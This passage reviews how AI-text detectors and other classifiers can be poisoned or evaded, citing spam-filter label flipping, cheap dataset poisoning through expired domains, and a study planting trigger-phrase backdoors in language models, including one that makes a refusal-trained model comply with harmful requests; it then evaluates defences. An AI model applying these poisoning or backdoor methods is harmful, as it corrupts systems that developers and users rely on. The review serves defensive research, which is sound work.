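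Some public detectors that weren't trained on these sets are also sensitive to formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed only the spacing and punctuation of AI-generated abstracts to match the human ones. After subtracting the effect of a control edit, this reversed 42–58% of the correct classifications made by a RoBERTa detector released with HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, but those figures match the average fall in the detector's score.) The average score from RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing program, barely changed.

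Formatting doesn't always matter this much. Detection barely worsened on the seven sets of text from other sources when Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the formatting differences. They also note that the RAID paper reports similar clues in its own benchmark and estimates that they had little effect on detection.

### AI writing in recent human text

A company that wants human text newer than Pangram's cut-off date needs to know how often people publish AI writing as their own. Kobak and colleagues (2025), cited by Voznyuk and Grabovoy, analyzed 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They estimate that 13.5% of the papers from 2024 were written with help from a language model.

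If the example company collected 10,000 of those abstracts and labelled them all "human", about 1,350 would have had such help. That is a much larger share than the 1% to 5% of poison in most of the image experiments, but the two aren't directly comparable, because "help" could mean that the author wrote the abstract and a language model corrected the grammar, and "human" isn't obviously the wrong label for that. As in the example of language model A, the risk would be greatest for an older model that authors still use but that the company no longer includes in its AI samples.

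The estimate also covers only one field and one year. TechRadar's *The disguise becomes part of the answer key* describes a study by Fırat Mıhcı that covers 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. Mıhcı is a computational linguist and the founder of HumanizeMy.ai, a humaniser company. He counted words that people associate with AI, such as "intricate" and "showcase", before and after late 2022:

| Field | Before, per 10,000 words | After, per 10,000 words |
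|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics | 1.9 | 14.0 |
| Neuroscience | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change in mathematics was too small to distinguish from chance.

Mıhcı argues that detectors are getting worse because rewritten AI text appears in journals under human names and detector companies then collect it as human writing. He has a commercial interest in people believing this. Kobak and colleagues' estimate independently supports the claim that researchers use language models widely, but it doesn't measure the effect on detectors. Mıhcı's study, as TechRadar describes it, didn't test that effect either.

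Word counts are also a poor measure of how much text is AI-generated. They can overestimate it, because people may pick up words they often read, but they can also underestimate it. "Delve" appeared in 2.75% of the abstracts from 2024 but only 0.12% of those collected so far from 2026. Authors may have stopped using language models, but more likely they or the models have started to avoid a word that had become a well-known sign of AI.

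### Attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter

The clearest account of attempts to poison a deployed classifier is *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, published it on his own website. He writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

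This is label flipping through a feedback button. The spammers needed only accounts that could send reports, not access to Google's systems or any knowledge of the model. The equivalent for the example company would be users who dispute correct verdicts on AI-generated essays.

Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the attempts made the filter worse. Google also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a change in one classifier might have had little effect on what reached people's inboxes. A Google spokesperson later told the Daily Dot that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback". Google evidently still considered the feedback worth using, but the 99.9% figure is for the whole system and doesn't show how the attacks affected the classifier.

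Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, or giving less weight to users who report a lot. He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same emails, and releasing it only if it gets a fixed set of test cases right. The example company could easily copy the per-user limit, though an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. Bursztein notes that criminals trade accounts in bulk for this reason.

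Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from past emails, and report that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make it useless. An attacker could also make it block particular emails that the victim wanted to receive. This was a research experiment on a much simpler system than Gmail, so the 1% figure may not apply to a large modern filter or a neural text detector.

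Bursztein also warns of attacks in the opposite direction, which try to get legitimate content flagged as abusive. His example is a group from the forum 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. This case doesn't show that a model was poisoned, because one-star ratings lower an app's average whether or not a classifier trains on them. But if a detector company trained on reports of "AI-generated" work, people could target a writer they disliked with large numbers of false reports.

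### Microsoft's Tay

Lists of poisoning attacks often include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. According to PCWorld, Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted that the company had made a "critical oversight" in preparing for abuse.

Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reports a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay both repeated the phrases and added them to its vocabulary. This was poisoning only if Tay learned the phrases and used them in other conversations. Otherwise, users were misusing a feature. Microsoft's statement is consistent with either explanation.

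Tay is therefore weak evidence about retraining, but it shows how quickly users can organise against a public system. That speed matters for any detector that adapts to the texts it receives. A company that updates its detector every quarter would have more time to notice such a campaign before training on the campaign's texts.

### The cost of getting poison into a dataset

An attacker may not need many accounts or much money. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images for about $60. The creators distribute these collections as lists of links, and some of the linked web addresses have expired. Anyone who buys one of those addresses can decide what later users of the list will download from it.

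Publishing an article may cost nothing, but expired web addresses could still matter to a company that relies on a cut-off date. If it downloads pages from a 2019 list again today, some may contain AI-generated text from the address's new owner. A copy saved in 2019 would not have this problem.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned texts an attacker would need to affect a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen words or word fragments. The documents were meant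 to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size but failed with 100. The larger models trained on more clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this dilution made little difference to the attack.

The attack was deliberately simple. Gibberish output is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers, and the random text would be fairly easy to filter out. Souly and colleagues therefore also tried a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened,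 at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned samples. This is some evidence that clean updates can weaken a backdoor in a large language model, as they did in some of the image experiments.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to how companies build text detectors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but added samples in which it complied after a trigger phrase. The number of poisoned samples again mattered much more than their share of the data. However, the experiments only tested models that generate text, not classifiers.

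In the theory of the moving mean, the attacker's *share* of the data limits the damage. This result differs, probably because no clean text contains the trigger. A model can learn to respond to the trigger without getting anything else wrong, so more clean data doesn't counteract the poison. Clean data does counteract mislabelled text from a familiar language model, because every correctly labelled text from that model moves the detector in the opposite direction. If this is right, collecting more data would protect the example company against ordinary label flipping but much less against an odd phrase planted in a few hundred "human" articles.

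### What outsiders can learn about commercial detectors

Detector companies' published data practices show where some of these problems could enter. The public datasets that GPTZero collects could contain wrong labels and misleading formatting like those in the audits. Checking the data before training could remove many of these flaws, and GPTZero may do this. Even if GPTZero never trains on the texts that users dispute, a coordinated group might use disputes to influence which kinds of writing it collects.

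Pangram's cut-off date doesn't protect it from formatting differences. Its AI "mirrors" match the human documents in topic and length, but their line breaks could still differ unless the company removes them. Removing them would be easy, and the RoBERTa results suggest it is worth checking for differences each time the company adds a new source of text.

Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that a detector had been poisoned, because it can start to miss texts after a poisoned update or when a new language model appears, as probably happened with Pangram and GPT-5.4. To tell which happened, they would need to see the training data or test the versions from before and after the update on the same texts. Companies rarely allow either, so the public may learn of a successful attack only if the company discloses it, as Google did with the attempts on Gmail.

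## Defences tried on text detectors

Researchers have tested several defences on text detectors, mostly against evasion. Defences against evasion usually add new examples to the training data, which gives attackers another way to poison it. Defences against poisoned text also exist, but their developers mostly tested them on classifiers of film reviews, online comments or news stories.

### Training a detector against a rewriter

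Adversarial training sets a detector against a program that tries to fool it. The rewriter takes a text known to be AI-generated and changes it so that the detector will accept it as human. The detector then trains on both versions with the label "AI", the rewriter adapts to the improved detector, and the cycle repeats. For a text $x$ with label $y$ and its rewritten version $\tilde x$, the detector minimises

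$$-\log P(y\mid x)\;-\;\alpha\,\log P(\text{AI}\mid\tilde x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the rewrites count.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, trained a detector called GREATER in this way, with $\alpha=1$. Their rewriter replaces a small share of the words and has access only to the detector's output. They started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, trained it on 8,000 texts, and ran a fifth of the AI-generated ones through the rewriter. They then attacked the detector with the same rewriter and 15 other methods, including paraphrasing and misspelling. The table shows how often an attack got an AI text past a detector that had caught the original.

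| Attack | Ordinary detector | GREATER |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 3.5% |
| Small changes to characters and formatting | 34.7% | 8.9% |
| GREATER's own rewriter | 96.6% | 46.1% |
| Average over all attacks | 45.2% | 5.5% |

The detector resists many attacks that were not used in its training, but the rewriter it was trained against still evades it almost half the time. Every text tested with the rewriter also evaded the version of GPTZero available at the time.

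The GREATER abstract reports an improvement of only 0.67 percentage points over OUTFOX, the best earlier defence. This understates the result because OUTFOX was tested only on the easier attacks, which succeeded 6.2% of the time against OUTFOX and 1.8% against GREATER. Among defences tested on every attack, the next best had an attack success rate of 15.7%.

Updating the rewriter during training matters a lot. When Li and colleagues trained the detector on a fixed set of rewrites instead, paraphrasing evaded it 34% of the time. A company that collects humanised text only once might therefore get much less protection.

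The attack success rate doesn't measure false alarms, so a detector that called every text AI-generated would get the best possible score, zero. The main results for GREATER don't include a false-alarm rate, but its results on German text allow a rough estimate. If half of those texts were human-written and the F1 score refers to the AI class, the detector flagged about half of the human-written texts. The same calculation gives about 60% for the ordinary detector, so adversarial training probably didn't cause the high false-alarm rate.

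### Learning from a few examples

*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) applied the same idea to detectors trained on very little data. The "poison" in the title is rewritten AI text that the developer deliberately adds to the training set with the correct label, and the paper does not test data poisoning.

The REACT system learns from only 32 to 256 labelled texts. Its rewriter, a small Llama model, rewrites whole passages to sound more human, guided by one very human-looking example and one very machine-like example. REACT sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 so that the steady supply of rewrites doesn't give the "AI" class too much weight. A second term in the loss pulls the detector's representations of a text and its rewrite together when they have the same label, and pushes them apart when they don't.

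Across four public benchmarks, REACT's average F1 was 93.7, compared with 88.8 for GREATER, the best of eight other detectors. Most of this 4.95-point lead comes from the smallest training sets. The lead averages about 14 points with 32 training texts but less than half a point with 256. A company with millions of training texts would have little reason to expect a similar gain.

Four kinds of attack (word replacement, paraphrasing, translation into German and back, and humanising by a language model) succeeded against REACT 10.0% of the time on average. But REACT also wrongly flagged about 8% of human texts, judging by its accuracy and F1 on test sets of 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts each. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, it caught 80.8% of ordinary AI text. Duan and colleagues chose that threshold using the test data, which a company couldn't do. They measured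 the attacks at the looser, standard threshold, so the attacks would probably succeed more often at the stricter one.

REACT also rewrites human texts during training and labels the results "AI". This labelling makes sense if the school or journal using the detector forbids AI rewriting, but it could increase false alarms for people who let a language model polish their own work.

If the example company adopted either system, it would know the origin of every rewrite it made, so an outsider couldn't mislabel one directly. The original texts are less safe, because an AI-generated article could enter the human pool. REACT would then label the article "human" and its rewrite "AI", and learn to separate the two. With 32 training texts, one such mistake affects 3% of the labelled data. Neither system would remove the article or stop a hidden trigger.

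### Keeping up with new disguises

GREATER and REACT each train a detector once, against a rewriter that adapts during training. The example company would also have to keep updating its detector as people invent new ways to evade it. The closest tested case in text moderation is *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which updated a BERT-based detector of toxic comments for nine disguises, one after another. The disguises included misspelled insults, symbols in place of letters, and distracting text around the comment. Each disguise had 2,584 training comments.

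A detector trained on a single disguise often did little better than guessing on the other disguises. ContiGuard stores some comments from earlier updates, mixes them into later training, and keeps the new detector's representation of them close to the old one's. It also asks a large language model what each disguised comment probably means and gives the answer to the detector. The table shows average accuracy after the ninth update, over four orders of the disguises.

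| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating with no protection | 78.3% |
| EWC | 79.3% |
| GEM (stored samples) | 81.0% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored samples | 84.7% |
| Training on all disguises together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |

The language model's notes account for more of the improvement than the stored samples do. Without the notes, ContiGuard is only one point ahead of GEM, an older continual-learning method. EWC helps much less here than it did in Sohail and colleagues' text detector.

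Kang and colleagues took their labels from an existing dataset, and disguising a comment doesn't change whether it is toxic, just as humanising a text doesn't change the fact that a language model wrote it. But a moderator can usually check a toxicity label by reading the comment, and can't usually check the label "human" by reading the essay.

ContiGuard's experiments contain no poisoned data. Its stored samples would help the example company's detector keep recognising text from an older humaniser, but if some samples had wrong labels, each update would train the detector on them again.

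### Removing words that don't fit

Among defences against poisoned text, the simplest look for the trigger itself. ONION assumes that a trigger is a word that doesn't belong in its sentence. It deletes each word in turn and uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how much more predictable the text becomes. *MSDT* (2022) gives the score for word $i$ as

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ its perplexity without the word. ONION removes words with high scores. It usually cleans texts as they reach the classifier, though a developer could also run it over the training data.

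ONION works well against rare words inserted at random. It misses a trigger that is a natural sentence, because such a sentence hardly changes the perplexity, as *RAP* (2021) points out. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that, on a set of news stories, one attack succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time after filtering, depending on the model, while another still succeeded every time.

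Gupta and colleagues tried the ONION defence on film reviews with 5% of the training data poisoned. It reduced the success rate of their own attack, which uses common words as triggers, from 66.2% to 60.3%. It also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 91.7% to 88.4%. ONION made attacks that use writing style or sentence structure as triggers slightly more successful.

The reviews averaged 19 words, and essays are much longer. Suppose GPT-2 gives each ordinary word a probability of 3% and a trigger word a probability of six in a million. Ignoring the effect on neighbouring words, deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity of a 20-word text from 51 to 33. In a 500-word essay, deleting it lowers the perplexity only from 33.9 to 33.3. The company would therefore have to score each sentence separately, which would still take hundreds of perplexity calculations per essay.

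The developer also needs some clean data to decide how odd a word must be before ONION removes it. *WeDef* (2022) describes setting aside correctly labelled texts for this.

In AI-text detection, removing surprising words could also make a person's essay look more like a language model's, because human writing tends to contain more of them than AI writing. The tests described here used film reviews, news stories and similar texts, where the classifier doesn't depend on this difference. In the running example, ONION might remove a nonsense word planted in articles labelled "human", but it would leave a natural-sounding phrase in place. It also wouldn't catch ordinary AI-generated articles, because their words fit together well.

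### Removing words tied to one label

A trigger has to be associated with the attacker's chosen label, so a defender can search for that association. DeBITE, which Gupta and colleagues propose as a defence against their own attack, calculates the $z$-score of every word for every label. It deletes words that score above 3 from the training texts before training the classifier.

On the same film reviews, DeBITE reduced the success rate of the common-word attack from 66.2% to 56.7% and that of the sentence-structure attack from 49.9% to 33.9%. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by about one percentage point. DeBITE was the best defence tested against both attacks. CUBE, which looks for texts with unusual internal representations, had no effect on any of the attacks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that poisoned texts stand out in this way only when their labels are wrong, and the labels in these attacks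 were correct.

DeBITE needs no new texts, but its threshold wouldn't suit a text detector trained on a large dataset. The $z$-score measures how unlikely an association is to have arisen by chance, so in a large dataset even a tiny difference gets a high score. If the two labels are equally common, a word found in 100 texts exceeds the threshold when 65% of those texts have the same label. For a word found in 10,000 texts, 51.5% is enough. People and language models use many common words at slightly different rates, so the filter would delete much of what the detector needs to learn.

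The company could instead use the score to choose phrases for a person to inspect. If an attacker planted an odd phrase in 250 "human" articles and it appeared in no AI text, its score would be about 16. Some innocent phrases, such as a website's copyright notice, would score just as high, but the company would want to remove those too.

This check wouldn't find the 100 articles by language model A that the company labelled "human" in the earlier example. Most of the words A tends to use also appear in correctly labelled text from other models, so the mislabelled articles would make those words look *less* tied to one label.

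### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Instead of searching for a trigger, a developer can assume that some labels are wrong and stop the classifier from trusting them completely. One standard technique builds the expected error rate into the loss. If a share $\rho$ of AI texts carry the label "human", the classifier's probability for that label becomes

$$P(\text{human})+\rho\,P(\text{AI})$$

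Suppose $\rho$ is 1% and the detector assigns a 99.9% probability of being AI-generated to a text labelled "human". Ordinary training on that label would pull the detector's score strongly towards "human". The correction reduces that pull by about 90%. If the detector assigns a probability of only 70%, the correction reduces the pull by about 3%.

In the running example, this would slow the forgetting of model A as long as the detector still recognised A's writing confidently. But if the update contains no correctly labelled text from A, every label on A's text still trains the detector towards the wrong answer. The correction would do little against a new language model whose text the detector can't classify confidently. The company would also need to estimate $\rho$ from a sample of texts whose origin it has checked.

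A simpler option is to run last quarter's detector over the new human pool and discard whatever it flags. Suppose that detector misses 5% of A's texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts. Out of 10,000 web texts, 100 of them by A, it would remove about 95 of A's texts and 99 human ones. That would be worthwhile if the company only wanted to stop label flipping.

The 99 human texts are valuable, though, because Pangram lowered its false-alarm rate by training on texts like these. To keep them safely, the company would have to verify the flagged texts another way, such as by checking the date of an archived copy.

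In GREATER, Li and colleagues use label smoothing, a mild form of noise-tolerant training that trains the detector to be slightly less than fully confident in each label. They attack the detector after training it on ordinary benchmark labels, so their experiments don't show how much smoothing would help against labels that an attacker had flipped.

*WeDef* uses rough rules, independent of the given labels, to divide the training data into reliable and unreliable parts. Such rules are harder to write for AI authorship than for topics or opinions, because the words typical of AI text keep changing.

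### Using only text of known origin

The most direct defence is to keep untrusted text out of the training data. Pangram's 2021 cut-off excludes every AI-generated article published since then, whether or not its author meant to poison a detector. It also excludes natural-sounding triggers planted in new articles, which the other defences could miss. The company would need to use copies saved at the time.

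Training only on text from before a cut-off date requires no fresh data, but it leaves the detector without examples of recent human writing. Ren and colleagues trained a fixed detector on abstracts from 2010, and it raised false alarms on writing from 2020. This suggests that old text won't represent a company's users indefinitely.

The company could collect recent writing done under supervision, for example in an exam room. That would be too expensive for a training set of millions of documents but affordable for a test set. If a new detector flagged none of 300 supervised essays, the company could be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on that kind of writing was below 1%.

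The AI samples need the same care. If the company generated all of them itself, it would be protected from doctored public collections, but it would have to keep access to older language models or store enough of their output. Restricting sources wouldn't remove a backdoor from a downloaded pre-trained model, and the company would still have to clean the dataset to remove accidental clues such as line breaks.

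### Captured humanised text

A detector company has good reason to train on the humanised text that people use to evade its detector. GREATER did far better when trained on fresh rewrites than on fixed ones, and GPTZero already trains on output from humaniser services. Whether attackers can use this training to poison the detector depends on how the company gets the text.

A detector company that sends its own AI-generated essays to a humaniser knows that the results should be labelled "AI". But the humaniser's operator could recognise the company's account and return text designed to damage the detector. If the operator returned a real student's essay, the company would label human text "AI", though it could catch this by comparing each result with the essay it sent. A phrase added to every result would be harder to notice, and the detector might then flag anyone who used it, as Dingfelder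 and Riess's detector did with chatbot phrases. However, nearly all of their AI samples contained such a phrase, and an attacker might control only a few of the company's samples.

Text that users report as humanised is riskier, because the company doesn't know who wrote it. Suppose it accepts 200 essays by second-language writers as captured AI text. If its human pool contains only 100 similar essays, two-thirds of the examples in that style will be labelled "AI", and the detector may learn to flag the style. With 1,000 similar essays in the human pool, the share would be 17%. The attempts to skew Gmail's filter show that people will try to manipulate this kind of feedback. Test-time adaptation would create a similar opportunity for manipulation without anyone submitting a report.

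No one seems to have measured how much captured text can damage a text detector. An experiment could add a few false reports or planted phrases to GREATER's training data and compare the gain in resistance to evasion with the rise in false alarms.

The table brings together the main test results for the named defences.

| Defence | Attack tested | Type of text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREATER | Evasion, 16 methods | Human and AI text | Average success fell from 45.2% to 5.5% |
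| REACT | Evasion, 4 methods | Human and AI text | Average success was 10.0% |
| ContiGuard | Evasion, 9 disguises in sequence | Toxic and harmless comments | Accuracy was 86.5% after the last update |
| ONION | Poisoning with common-word triggers | Film reviews | Success fell from 66.2% to 60.3% |
| DeBITE | Poisoning with common-word triggers | Film reviews | Success fell from 66.2% to 56.7% |
| DeBITE | Poisoning with sentence-structure triggers | Film reviews | Success fell from 49.9% to 33.9% |
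| CUBE | Poisoning with common-word triggers | Film reviews | Success stayed at 66.2% |
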